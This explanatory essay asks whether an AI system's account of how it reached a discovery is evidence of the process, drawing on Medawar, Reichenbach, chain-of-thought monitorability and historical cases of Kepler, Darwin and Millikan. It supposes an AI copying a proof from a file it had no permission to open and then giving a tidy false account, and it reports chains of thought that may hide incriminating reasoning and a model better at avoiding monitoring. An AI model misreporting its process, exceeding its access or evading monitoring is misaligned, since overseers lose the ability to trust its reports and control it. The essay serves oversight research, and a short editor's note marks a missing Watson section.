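# Can an AI system's account of how it made a discovery count as evidence of the process?

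## What an account of a discovery is, and what would make it evidence

An account of a discovery is a statement by the discoverer, human or machine, of how they arrived at a result. The process is the steps, sources and causes that in fact led to it. Scientists give such accounts in papers, lectures and memoirs, and historians who compared them with letters and notebooks have often found that the discoverer had reconstructed the story afterwards. AI systems now make discoveries, and their developers publish accounts along with the results. When OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, the company released the proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians, and an abridged version of the text the model had written while it worked.

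In a simpler, invented case, a system proves a theorem, and a proof checker, a program that verifies every line, confirms the proof. When someone asks how it found the proof, the system replies that it first tried induction, got stuck on one case, and therefore turned to a lemma from another field. An overseer, meaning a person who checks what an AI system did and whether to trust it to continue, has to decide how much to trust that reply. The proof is valid whether or not the reply is true. But the system might have copied the proof from a file it had no permission to open, or run through thousands of candidates and kept the one that passed, and either would change what the overseer should expect of it next time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating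 incidents afterwards, and a system's statements about its own work can come up in any of these.

### Medawar's complaint about the scientific paper

The best-known attack on scientists' accounts came from Peter Medawar, an immunologist and Nobel laureate, in a 1963 BBC radio talk. In the printed text, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), he answered yes, in the sense that the paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work. He did not mean that papers misstate facts, or that the interpretations in them are wrong or deliberately mistaken.

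Medawar's case rested on the order of a paper's sections. A biology paper runs from an introduction through previous work, methods and results to a discussion. By convention, the writer lists facts in the results without interpreting them, then asks in the discussion, as if for the first time, whether they mean anything. A reader who takes this for the order of events will picture a scientist who observed nature without expectations, gathered facts, and derived a general law from them. Medawar traced this picture to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that induction, the passage from particular observations to a general rule, both discovers the rule and proves it.

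Medawar thought this impossible. He argued that nobody observes without prejudice, because what people notice depends on what they have noticed before. He also argued that discovering an idea and testing it are separate acts, and that observations cannot establish with certainty a generalisation that contains more information than they do. He preferred the view, which he credited to Karl Popper and before him to William Whewell, that a scientist begins with a guess. The scientist uses the guess to decide which experiments are worth doing and which observations are relevant, then tests its consequences by experiment. Medawar therefore wanted scientific papers to open with the discussion, and scientists to stop being ashamed of guessing.

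Medawar's talk makes a strong argument but offers little evidence. He gave no case in which anyone had compared a paper with the records of the work. He called his thesis a hypothesis and left the facts to later speakers, and the BBC (1964) listing for the repeat broadcast describes the rest of the series as testing it. Sixty years later, *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?* (Tregoning, 2026) largely agrees with him. It too offers a scientist's testimony about scientists, adding from experience that the first figure in a paper often shows the last experiment anyone did.

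Kozlov and Stuart (2024), in *Scientific experimental articles are modernist stories*, point out that researchers can only interpret results once they have them, and often learn from the results which question their work has answered. An introduction that says they asked that question from the start is then partly fiction. Kozlov and Stuart suggest that this may be tolerable because it helps readers understand the findings, provided the core content stays true. That seems fair to readers who want the findings, but readers who want the process get a reconstruction, an account that rebuilds the path to a result instead of reporting it, and they cannot tell from the paper alone which parts of the path are real.

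The epidemiology paper *From ideas to studies* cites Medawar and then says that scientists describe their real thought processes outside their papers, in memoirs and in inaugural or farewell lectures. But a memoir is a retrospective account, written after its author has learned the result, and memoirists have reputations and readers to think of. Historians could check whether memoirs describe the process more accurately than papers do for Johannes Kepler and James Watson, because letters and manuscripts survive.

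### Discovery and justification

Twenty-five years before Medawar treated the gap between paper and process as a defect, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach had treated it as normal. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and skips steps that a complete argument would need. He left the study of actual thinking to psychology. He argued that the theory of knowledge deals with a logical substitute, the chain of steps that would justify the conclusion, which he called a rational reconstruction, borrowing the term from Rudolf Carnap. He gave the example of a mathematician, whose published demonstration of a new theorem comes close to a rational reconstruction but notoriously differs from the way the mathematician found the theorem. Philosophers have used his names for the two sides, the context of discovery and the context of justification,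 ever since.

Reichenbach concluded that nobody may object to a reconstruction on the ground that the actual thinking was different. But he did require some correspondence with what the thinker thought, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that his view is more complex than the version later philosophers made standard. Popper held, more bluntly, that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but has no bearing on whether the idea is valid. Mostly from the 1970s on, philosophers have objected that discovery involves reasoning that one can analyse and improve. Even they agree that a good method of finding hypotheses does not guarantee that they are correct.

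Whether a proof is correct depends only on its lines, so it can be correct even if the story of how someone found it is false. The same lines can come from a flash of insight, a long series of failures, a mechanical search or somebody else's notebook. When a proof checker confirms an AI system's theorem, the overseer therefore learns a great deal about the theorem but very little about how the system found the proof or whether its account is true. The check does rule out processes that could hardly have produced the proof, such as typing at random.

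### How a language model writes a chain of thought and an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next piece of text. To write, the model takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model uses this process both to write a proof and to answer a question about how it found the proof.

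A reasoning model writes text, often at length, before it gives its answer. This text is called the chain of thought. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of text that led to rewarded answers more likely. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so training shapes the chain of thought only indirectly, through how useful it is for reaching a rewarded answer.

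Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a model's written reasoning can be part of how it reaches an answer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the computation for each token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. Results from an upper layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input at the next step. A long enough chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the written text at some point. The chain of thought serves as working memory, like scratch paper for a person multiplying large numbers. Korbak and colleagues infer that on hard enough tasks some of the reasoning a model uses has to appear in the chain of thought and that, by default, people can read it.

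A chain of thought shows only some of a model's reasoning, however. Shorter computations can stay inside the network, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought might contain only innocent reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden. They also expect that reasoning could become less visible, for example if developers train the chain of thought to look good or adopt designs that reason without words. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model performed better and was also better at avoiding monitoring.

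A later explanation is less directly connected to the process than the chain of thought is. Suppose someone asks the model a day later how it found a proof, and its context contains the proof but not the chain of thought or any other record of the work. The model can then base its answer only on the proof and its weights, which were trained on many human accounts of how people find proofs.

### Layers of record

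It helps to sort the material that surrounds a discovery by how close it lies to the process.

| Layer | Human scientist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A theorem or a measured effect | The same |
| Exposition | The published paper | The written-out proof, a companion paper |
| Retrospective account | A memoir, lecture or interview | A reply to "how did you find this?" |
| Working record | Notebooks, letters, drafts | The raw chain of thought, logs of searches and files opened |
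| Internal activity | Activity in the brain | Activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each token |

A working record has a clear advantage over a retrospective account because whoever produced it did not yet know how the work would end. It can still be selective, since neither people nor models record all of their reasoning.

AI companies often shorten and reword a system's chain of thought for readers, which produces another document between the working record and the public explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe four stages, which are the internal computation, the raw trace, this reworded version and the explanation that users see. Information can be lost or distorted at each step. A company that summarises a trace may cut the hedges, backtracking and self-corrections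 that a reader would need to judge how confident the reasoning was, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. In the explanation for users, the company may then favour clarity, policy or persuasion over accuracy. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on the first two stages, so their warning about the later ones rests on argument, and they give no measured rate of loss. Their concern is close to Medawar's complaint that biologists left out their guesses and false starts.

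### Steps, sources and causes

The system in the invented case made three claims in one sentence. It said that it tried induction first (a claim about steps), that it used a lemma from another field (a claim about sources), and that it changed course because the induction got stuck (a claim about a cause). An overseer who confirms one of these claims has not confirmed the others.

Steps are the easiest to check, because a working record should show a failed induction if there was one. For sources, a log can show which files and web pages the system opened during the work, but not what it reproduced from its training data, because it can do that without opening anything.

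Causes are much harder to establish. The chain of thought may show the induction failing and the lemma appearing on the next line, but the failure may not be why the system turned to the lemma. Perhaps it would have done so anyway. To find out, someone would have to change the circumstances and run the system again, or intervene on the computation inside it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what caused the output. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard for it, with two conditions, both of which an entirely plausible reason can fail: the network's activations must encode the content of the stated step, and that encoding must contribute causally to the output.

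### When a statement counts as evidence

Courts face a similar problem with testimony and traces, and legal scholars have borrowed a measure for it from probability theory. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two rival hypotheses. For an account of a discovery it is

**P(statement | process as claimed) / P(statement | process otherwise)**

where the vertical bar means "given". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for using it: the odds after hearing the evidence equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before. A ratio above one supports the claim, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of exactly one leaves matters where they were.

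Suppose a child shows a parent a page of correct sums and says, "I did them myself." From past experience, the parent already puts the odds that the child did them at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Children who did their own sums would say this 98 times in 100, and children who copied would say it 90 times in 100. The ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, which raises the odds to about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 81%. The statement is probably true, but it is very weak evidence because the parent was almost as confident before hearing it. Suppose instead that the parent had found a sheet of crossed-out attempts. If 60 in 100 children who do their own sums leave such a sheet and only 5 in 100 who copy do, the ratio is 12, which raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 48 to 1, a probability of 98%.

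People easily go wrong by looking at only one of the two probabilities. *Legal Probabilism* gives an example in which a prosecutor shows that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse rock back and forth. The figure for abused children might also be 3%, in which case the ratio would be one and a child's rocking would be no evidence of abuse, however damning the prosecutor's figure sounds. Similarly, people judging an account of a discovery may notice that an honest discoverer would very likely give it, but forget to consider how likely others would be to give the same account.

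For an AI system, the second probability may well be high. Korbak and colleagues note that training puts pressure on a model's ordinary outputs to look helpful and harmless, and a clear, sensible story of discovery looks helpful whatever the process was. If a model would tell much the same story whether it had an insight, searched by brute force or copied, the story is weak evidence of which one happened. The strength of the evidence also depends on which alternative the overseer is considering. A detailed description of a failed induction may be good evidence against copying but no evidence about why the system then chose the lemma. The homework figures are invented, but researchers can estimate real ones for language models by setting up cases in which they know the process and counting how often the model gives each account.

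Several documents that agree do not automatically make a stronger case than one. After a robbery in Los Angeles in 1964, an expert witness multiplied the rarity of a beard, a moustache, a blond ponytail and other features to reach a chance of 1 in 12 million that a random couple would have them all. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction because multiplying is valid only if the features are independent, and men with beards often have moustaches. The documents around an AI discovery can be far more closely linked than beards and moustaches are. If a company summarises a chain of thought and the model then writes an explanation from the summary, the two will agree because one came from the other. An overseer therefore needs corroboration from a source that does not depend on the system giving the account.

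## Kepler's and Watson's discovery stories checked against letters and manuscripts

Johannes Kepler published two of his laws of planetary motion in the *Astronomia nova* ("New Astronomy") of 1609. A planet moves in an ellipse, an oval with two special points called foci, and the Sun lies at one focus. A line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves fastest when it is nearest the Sun. Unlike the papers Medawar complained about, the book also gives an unusually full account of the discovery, including hundreds of pages of Kepler's guesses and false starts. Historians have since compared this account with his letters and manuscripts, and one of them redid his arithmetic.

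### The story Kepler told

Mars was hard for astronomers to model because its speed varies so much. According to Tufts University's course notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), Mars appears to move 40 percent faster on one side of the sky than on the other, in a pattern that repeats every 687 days. Since antiquity astronomers had tried to reproduce such motions by combining circles. In the second century, Ptolemy placed the Earth a little to one side of the centre of a planet's circle and put another point, the equant, equally far from the centre on the opposite side. The planet's speed varied so that its motion would look uniform from the equant. Astronomers call this a bisected eccentricity because the centre of the circle is halfway between the Earth and the equant.

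Kepler began work on Mars in 1600 as an assistant to Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer whose observations were the most accurate anyone had made. In *Astronomia nova*, he first shows that the rival systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho predict practically the same appearances. He then builds the most general model he can in the traditional style, with a circular orbit and an equant whose distance from the centre he leaves open. He fitted it to Tycho's observations by repeated guessing and checking. In a passage that the tutorial website Kepler's Discovery quotes, he asks the weary reader for compassion because he had done this "at least seventy times". The model, which he called the vicarious hypothesis, gave the direction of Mars from the Sun very well but the wrong distances.

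At this point in the book Kepler turns to physics. He asks what force moves the planets, reworks the theory of the Earth's motion, and returns to Mars. He shows that a circular orbit contradicts the distances he has calculated. He then tries an oval and a curve he named the *via buccosa*, or puffy-cheeked path. Both fail, and he arrives at the ellipse.

Voelkel (2001) points out in *The Composition of Kepler's Astronomia nova* that Ptolemy and Copernicus had set out their theories deductively, with few clues to how they had found them. Kepler, by contrast, promised in his introduction "an historical presentation of my discoveries", including the wanderings and even the chance events that had led him to them. Dorsey (2012) quotes the passage at length in *Kepler's "War on Mars" and the Usurpation of Seventeenth-Century Astronomy*.

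Many readers believed Kepler's account because few authors would invent failures of their own. In his biography *The Watershed* (1960), Arthur Koestler said he had tried to retrace the tortuous progress of Kepler's thought, and he marvelled at the mixture of "the clean and the unclean" in Kepler's method. A historian who reads Kepler's book this way treats an account written afterwards as a record made during the work.

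Voelkel holds that Kepler never claimed to be giving a true history of his research. That seems a little generous, since Kepler promised a history in his introduction. But in the same paragraph he told readers that he had borrowed the historical method from the orators, because he had many new things to present and needed to win their assent and avoid the suspicion that he was chasing novelty.

### Donahue's arithmetic

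William Donahue, a historian of science, found the best-known discrepancy while translating the book into English, when he redid Kepler's calculations to check his understanding of the Latin. He published the result in 1988 in the *Journal for the History of Astronomy*. Broad (1990) reported it in the New York Times in *After 400 Years, a Challenge to Kepler*.

The trouble lay in chapter 53, where Kepler describes a way of finding the distance of Mars from the Sun by triangulation. The Sun, the Earth and Mars form a triangle. An astronomer who knows the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and two of the triangle's angles, can calculate the rest. The angle at the Earth comes from observing where Mars appears in the sky. The angle at the Sun requires the direction of Mars as seen from there, which Kepler could take from the vicarious hypothesis. If E is the angle at the Earth and M the angle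 at Mars, the law of sines gives

**distance of Mars from Sun = distance of Earth from Sun × sin E / sin M**

This calculation does not assume an ellipse. If Kepler used it to find the distances for many dates, and they agreed with those an elliptical orbit requires, the agreement would be evidence for the ellipse. He presented a large table of positions as a check of this kind.

Donahue followed the stated method and got different numbers. After repeated failures to reproduce the table, he tried other methods, and eventually found one that gave Kepler's figures. It started from the ellipse and the area law. In modern notation, one takes the time since Mars was closest to the Sun, expresses it as an angle T, and solves

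**T = u − e sin u**

for an auxiliary angle u, where e measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. The distance is then a(1 − e cos u), where a is half the ellipse's length. Whoever computes a table this way gets distances that agree with the ellipse because the ellipse produced them. Donahue told Broad that Kepler had claimed to take the positions from the earlier theory, when "all of them were generated from the ellipse". In his paper he used harsher words, calling the table "a fraud, a complete fabrication".

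Distances that Kepler had triangulated would be more likely to match the ellipse if Mars moved in one than if it did not. Distances calculated from the ellipse would match it in either case, so the likelihood ratio is one. The table therefore does not support the theory, even though the ellipse is correct to a very good approximation.

Donahue's inference is strong because it rests on many numbers. If Kepler had triangulated, he would have been very unlikely to produce by accident a whole table that disagrees with triangulation and agrees with a different calculation. Donahue needed no private document to make the inference, because Kepler had printed both the figures and the method he said he used. For nearly four centuries, nobody had publicly shown that the figures did not come from that method.

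The geometry helps explain why Kepler did not simply print his triangulated distances. Suppose Mars is one and a half times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the angle at the Sun is 10 degrees. An error of one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) in that angle changes the calculated distance of Mars by nearly a tenth of a percent. The orbit of Mars is less than half a percent narrower than it is long, so an error of about five minutes would change the distance by as much as the whole difference between the ellipse and a circle. Donahue, in a passage quoted in Kepler's Discovery, concluded that Kepler "could not possibly have used the triangulation to determine the orbit" and had used it only to guide his theorizing.

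That conclusion also rules out the simpler story that Kepler plotted points from Tycho's data and saw that they lay on an ellipse. Kepler did not tell this story himself, though popular writers do, and the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich told Scientific American that it is a myth. He said Tycho's observations showed that the orbit was not a circle, but did not by themselves show that it was an ellipse.

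### Replies to Donahue

Most of the experts Broad consulted defended Kepler without disputing the arithmetic. Walter Stewart, a researcher at the National Institutes of Health who was helping Congress investigate scientific fraud, doubted that Kepler's standards were the same as modern ones. Gingerich suggested that the table might have been legitimate rhetoric in its day, since Kepler could hardly have persuaded people to accept such a radical departure without appearing to have worked with great accuracy. Donahue thought that Kepler had "fudged a little" on a small point and that this should not hurt his reputation.

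Dorsey similarly proposes that historians treat the altered tables as a deliberate rhetorical strategy, whether or not they describe how Kepler made his discovery. This may be a fair way to judge Kepler's character or his skill as a writer, but it means giving up the tables as reliable evidence of where the numbers came from.

*Kepler's complicated way to truth*, a detailed reply in German by one of the editors of Kepler's collected works, contests Donahue's reading and sets chapter 53 within the calculation of the whole book. A reviewer for the mathematics database zbMATH judged the text complicated enough for competent scholars to interpret it differently, and sided with Kepler. But the reviewer's main reason was that Kepler was profoundly religious and regarded lying as a sin, and the reviewer admitted to having mostly avoided the details of the *Astronomia nova*. An argument from character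 is weak against a mismatch that anyone can recalculate. An argument that Donahue misread which method Kepler was describing would be much stronger, because it would remove the mismatch.

The reply also uses recalculation in Kepler's favour. Elsewhere in the book, Kepler gives a table for an orbit he calls oval. Max Caspar, an earlier editor, had taken this orbit to be an ellipse, which would suggest that Kepler already had the answer while he was still describing the search. According to the reply, the figures differ slightly from those for an ellipse, as they should if Kepler was telling the truth. Because recalculation exposed one table but supports another, a historian has to check the book claim by claim.

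### The order of the research

Donahue's finding was about where some figures came from. Voelkel used letters, manuscripts and other documents of the time to examine the order in which Kepler did the work and why he told it differently.

Voelkel shows that Kepler had been reasoning about physical causes for years before the best model of the traditional kind failed, although the *Astronomia nova* has him turn to them only after that failure. In his first book, the *Mysterium cosmographicum* (1596), Kepler had already proposed that a force from the Sun moves the planets and weakens with distance. He had also applied the idea within a single orbit, arguing that a planet should slow down as it moves away from the Sun, which would explain why Ptolemy's equant worked. This explanation did not fit the Earth, because astronomers had always given it a simple eccentricity without an equant.

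During his first few months with Tycho, Kepler found that the Earth's eccentricity had to be bisected like those of the other planets, which encouraged his physical approach. He presents this finding in part 3 of the *Astronomia nova* to justify the turn to physics, after an exhaustive trial of the traditional model in part 2. But he had not finished the research for part 2 when he made the finding, so he was already pursuing physics with some success before the failure that supposedly drove him to it was complete.

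Kepler had good reason to prefer the other order. Astronomers of the time divided their subject into cosmography, which dealt with the form of the world and could draw on physics, and the theory of planetary motions, which belonged to mathematics. Most of them thought physical reasoning had no place in the theory of planetary motions. Voelkel found that the first readers of the *Mysterium* were fairly friendly to its scheme of fitting the five regular solids between the spheres of the planets, but all disliked its physical explanation of the equant. The theologians at Tübingen, Kepler's old university, had suppressed a chapter that reconciled Copernicus with Scripture and urged him to "play the part of the pure mathematician". Tycho also objected vehemently to his use of physical principles.

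The objections gained legal force after Tycho died in 1601. Kepler quarrelled with Tycho's heirs over who could profit from the observations, and Tycho's son-in-law, Franz Tengnagel, gained and used the right to censor any work Kepler based on them. Christian Longomontanus, who had been Tycho's chief assistant, implored Kepler by letter to give up physical astronomy and ridiculed the *Mysterium*. Kepler replied with a long letter that defended the course of his research in a narrative much like the one he later printed. Voelkel argues that this pressure also led Kepler to leave most of his metaphysical reasoning out of the *Astronomia nova*, although he still believed in it and published more of it in 1619. The book looks modern partly because of that omission.

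David Fabricius, a pastor and amateur astronomer in East Frisia, had a friendlier influence on the book. He and Kepler corresponded about Mars while Kepler was working on it, and Voelkel compares the exchange to peer review. Fabricius asked for particular demonstrations before he would accept Kepler's innovations, and Voelkel traces several chapters to his queries. One example is the *via buccosa*, which came from a real mistake in how Kepler had placed Mars on the ellipse. When Kepler described the correct construction to Fabricius without explaining why the simpler one failed, Fabricius found the complexity suspicious. Kepler therefore led readers of the book through the failure first, because it helped to persuade them.

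Fabricius later proposed theories that used only circular motions. The third reproduced an ellipse that seemed practically indistinguishable from Kepler's, and Kepler attacked it viciously and broke off the correspondence. Voelkel attributes this reaction to the argument of Kepler's book. Kepler wanted readers to accept physical astronomy, and with it the reality of a Sun-centred system, on the ground that only physical reasoning had led him to the right orbit. That argument would fail if someone could reach the same orbit with circles.

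Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification does not fit this case neatly, because Kepler used the story of his discovery as part of the justification. He suggested that an open-minded astronomer would be forced into physics, as he had been, but this depended on his story, which differed from the actual history.

### What the records confirm

The documents confirm part of Kepler's narrative, that he started from circles. In a letter of 1 June 1601 to the Italian astronomer Giovanni Magini, which the notes to *Kepler's complicated way to truth* reproduce in Latin, he wrote that every planet runs through "a most constant and most exact circle" in each revolution. He did not yet know the answer, so he could not have been feigning the error for a book about correcting it.

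Evidence also supports Kepler's account of his later false starts. Voelkel finds that after Tycho's death Kepler began to use a version of the area law and to experiment with oval orbits. Kepler first listed a book on Mars among the works he would produce as imperial mathematician two and a half years before he discovered the ellipse. According to Broad, he had completed at least 51 chapters by early 1605 and discovered the ellipse that April. Much of the book therefore began as something close to a working record, though Kepler later arranged it. The disputed table is in chapter 53, beyond that point.

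Kepler's letters also show that he reached the ellipse more gradually than a single moment of insight would suggest. In one he wrote that the truth lay in the middle, "as if the path of Mars were a perfect ellipse". In a later one he told Fabricius that he had now found the planet's path, which was an ellipse or differed imperceptibly from one. He had evidently used the ellipse as a comparison before he adopted it as the answer.

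### Candour as evidence

Readers trusted Kepler's narrative largely because he admitted so many mistakes in it. People usually hide their mistakes, so an author who admits them seems to be putting accuracy before reputation. But the admission is good evidence of accuracy only if an author who was rearranging the story would have been less likely to make it. Kepler would have wanted his failures in the book whether or not he reported their order correctly, because each traditional model that failed gave readers a reason to follow him into physics, and each wrong turn made his final construction look less arbitrary.

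The errors Kepler confessed were also convenient. He admitted to bad guesses, tedious calculations and curves that did not fit, all of which he had overcome by the end. He did not admit that he had favoured physics from the start or, if Donahue is right, that he had calculated his check from the theory it was supposed to test. Those admissions would have damaged his argument. Most of the confessions he did make helped it, so readers learn less from them than they would from damaging ones.

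### How far letters and manuscripts reach

Dated documents are most useful for establishing the order of events. If they show that Kepler bisected the Earth's eccentricity before he completed the traditional model, a later account that reverses the order is wrong. Documents can also show what a discoverer had read or received, and recalculating a table can show which method produced it. In each case the historian can test a definite claim against evidence that could contradict it.

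Letters also need care, because their writers have readers in mind too. Kepler wrote his long letter to Longomontanus during the period of the work, but he was defending himself against a critic, and the letter's narrative resembles the book's. Their agreement adds little evidence, since Kepler was making the same case in both. The letter to Magini is better evidence because Kepler wrote it in 1601, before he had a story to defend.

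Reasons are harder to recover than dates. Nobody has produced a document in which Kepler explains why he filled the table as he did. He may have meant to deceive, or he may have trusted the ellipse so completely that he thought the calculated values were better than anything he could triangulate, and the table would contain the same numbers either way.

How Kepler arrived at the ellipse is also uncertain. He knew the shape well from studying the ancient geometer Apollonius on ellipses and related curves for his work on optics. Kepler's Discovery adds that the ellipse removed difficulties he had met when he used areas to calculate positions on a circle. According to the Tufts notes, Isaac Newton remarked some 80 years later that Kepler had only guessed that the orbit was an ellipse. The letters show when Kepler wrote the idea down and what he had already tried, but not the thoughts he never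 put on paper or how much each of these influences affected him.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the Watson half of this section is missing. None of the pages supplied covers the 1953 and 1954 papers, The Double Helix or Cobb and Comfort (2023), and the remit requires works to be read before they are reported. -->

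## Laboratory notebooks compared with papers and memoirs

Kepler wrote his letters to people he wanted to persuade, but a laboratory notebook usually has no reader except its owner, who therefore has less reason to tidy it. Medawar wanted evidence of this kind. *The scientific imagination* (Holton, 1998) quotes his remark that only "unstudied evidence" would do, "and that means listening at a keyhole". Gerald Holton, a physicist and historian of science, regards notebooks as one of the best ways for a historian to get close to such evidence.

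### Darwin's memoir

Charles Darwin began his autobiography, *Recollections of the development of my mind & character*, in 1876, nearly forty years after he first worked on the origin of species. *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography* reprints a passage in which he says that he opened his first notebook in July 1837 and "worked on true Baconian principles", collecting facts wholesale and "without any theory". (In the early seventeenth century, Francis Bacon had urged investigators to gather facts patiently before generalising.) Darwin soon saw that breeders produce useful animals and plants by selection, but for some time he could not see how selection might work in nature. In October 1838 he happened to read Thomas Malthus's essay on population "for amusement", and it "at once struck" him that in the struggle for existence favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones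 to disappear.

Darwin's notebooks contradict the claim that he had no theory. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he had a theory about reproduction, so the early notebooks concentrate on heredity and related topics. He drew three trees in the first notebook, one of which has become an emblem of evolutionary thinking. He drew it to try to solve a specific problem, the numerical balance between extinct and living species. He blocked off the extinct branches with a short line and let the living ones continue, because at that stage he needed new species to replace old ones at a consistent rate. He would have had no use for such a diagram if he had only been collecting facts.

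Darwin's story about Malthus fits the records better. *Malthus On Population* (Carr, 2017) dates the reading to 28 September 1838, so Darwin's memory was wrong by only a few days. That date falls within the period of his third notebook, which he kept from 15 July to 2 October according to *Darwin's notebooks on transmutation of species* (1960). But Darwin still had his notebooks and may have looked the dates up, in which case his accuracy about dates is little evidence of how well he remembered the rest. According to the Correspondence Project, he also gave up the reproductive theory in September, after reading Malthus. This order of events supports his claim that the book mattered, though it cannot show whether he would have reached natural selection without it.

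Darwin's memoir omits the theory he abandoned, and this changes the part that Malthus played. In the memoir, reading Malthus gives Darwin a theory when he had none, but the notebooks show that it led him to replace one he already held. Darwin was not necessarily dishonest, since he may well have remembered having no theory at all, four decades after discarding this one. But the memoir still presents the picture of science that Medawar attacked, in which an observer gathers facts without expectations, even though a memoir is where scientists are supposed to describe their real thinking.

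### Millikan's oil drops

Robert Millikan, a physicist at the University of Chicago, measured the charge of the electron by timing tiny drops of oil between two metal plates. With the electric field off, a drop fell at a speed v₁ that depended on its size. With the field on, it rose at a speed v₂ that also depended on its charge. Occasionally the drop caught a charged particle from the air, which changed v₂. This gave Millikan two ways to find the unit of charge. The sum v₁ + v₂ is proportional to the total charge on the drop, and a change in v₂ is proportional to the charge it has gained or lost. If charge comes in equal units, dividing each set of figures by suitable whole numbers should give the same unit, e.

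Air complicates the calculation. The standard formula for its resistance, Stokes' law, treats it as continuous, but a very small drop can slip between the molecules. As Wilcox (2016), in *Robert A. Millikan meets the credibility revolution*, explains, Millikan corrected for this with a straight-line approximation:

**e₁^(2/3) = e^(2/3) × (1 + b/pa)**

Here e₁ is the uncorrected value from one drop, a is the drop's radius, p is the air pressure, and b is a constant that Millikan estimated from the drops themselves. The correction is smallest for large drops, but these fall too fast to time accurately by hand.

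From 1910 Millikan's opponent Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, reported charges far smaller than e, which he called subelectrons. Early that year Millikan had mentioned in print that he had discarded one uncertain observation, which gave a value about 30 percent too low, and Ehrenhaft later used the remark against him. When Millikan published his improved measurement in August 1913, with results for 58 drops, he wrote in italics that this was "not a selected group of drops" but every drop he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. He repeated the claim in his book *The Electron*, adding "no single one being omitted".

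In a study first published in 1978, Holton compared this statement with two surviving notebooks that run from 28 October 1911 to 16 April 1912, and found about 140 identifiable runs. In *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results* (1998), Allan Franklin, another historian of physics, counted 175 drops. Millikan had observed 68 of them before 13 February 1912, while he was still struggling with air currents in the apparatus, and Franklin accepts that he had good reason to leave those out. The fairest comparison starts on 13 February, when Millikan observed the first drop that he published. From then until 16 April, a little over 60 days, he experimented on 107 drops, published 58 and left out 49. Franklin examined the 49 to find out why Millikan had excluded them.

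| Franklin's explanation for the omission | Drops |
|---|---|
| Millikan never calculated e, probably because he already had enough drops | 22 |
| Very small drop, for which the correction to Stokes' law was unreliable | 12 |
| Too few measurements | 5 |
| The value of e disagreed with what Millikan expected | 5 |
| Apparatus not working properly | 2 |
| No apparent reason | 2 |
| The drop of 16 April 1912, which gave about 0.6 of e | 1 |

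Millikan's comments in the notebooks show him judging the drops as he went. Holton quotes "Very low Something wrong" from November 1911 and "Publish this Beautiful one" from the following February. On 13 March 1912 Millikan recorded a drop for which the two methods agreed to about 0.1 percent, and he published it. For the next drop they differed by about 1 percent. He noted that the error was high and that he would not use it. Apparently later, he added that it was probably all right but not important. Holton points out that Ehrenhaft could have used this second drop to support his own case. Millikan had divided its figures by 11, 13 and 14, but dividing them by 10.9, 12.9 and 13.9 brings the two methods into almost exact agreement, as one would expect if the smallest charge were a tenth of e.

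The 1913 paper contains a second false statement, that Millikan calculated e only from the total charge on each drop. Franklin found that for at least 19 of the 58 published drops, Millikan had used the other method, an average of the two, or some other combination. Millikan had also left out individual timings for 30 of the 58.

None of this made much difference to the answer. Millikan based his final value on the 23 drops that needed a correction of less than 6 percent. When both calculations use the same figure for the viscosity of air, Millikan's method gives 4.778 for these drops, in units of 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, and Franklin's recalculation from almost all the drops gives 4.780. The modern value is 4.803, so Millikan's published figure of 4.774 was about 0.6 percent too low. That error is more than ten times the effect of the selection, and Franklin attributes most of it to the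 viscosity figure. The selection mainly made the measurement look slightly more precise than it was.

### Were the exclusions justified?

Holton largely defends Millikan's judgement. He argues that while an experiment is still unreliable, a physicist has to decide which readings come from the phenomenon and which from dust, draughts or a failing battery. Someone who drops a promising idea at the first bad reading will rarely establish anything new. Holton calls the necessary attitude "suspension of disbelief" and contrasts Millikan with Ehrenhaft, whose group appears to have used all its readings, good and bad, and reported finding subelectrons. He also denies that Millikan was merely stubborn. In his next major project, Millikan spent years testing Einstein's equation for the photoelectric effect, expecting it to fail, and reported that it was right.

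Franklin's verdict is more mixed. He accepts Millikan's exclusion of the early drops, some timings within a drop, and late drops that Millikan did not need. He rejects the exclusion of drops for which Millikan had already calculated e, and the switching between methods, because in both cases Millikan could see which choice gave the number he wanted. Franklin concludes that Millikan tuned his procedure to get the desired result, and that the two false statements in the paper seem "designed to conceal that selectivity".

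Wilcox, an economist, adds that Millikan did disclose one kind of selection. Millikan wrote in the 1913 paper that he mostly used drops that took 10 to 40 seconds to fall, because fast drops are hard to time and slow ones drift in air currents. He gave sensible reasons for having limits, but not for choosing those two. Wilcox is amused that critics have ignored this rule for four decades, though it is printed in the paper.

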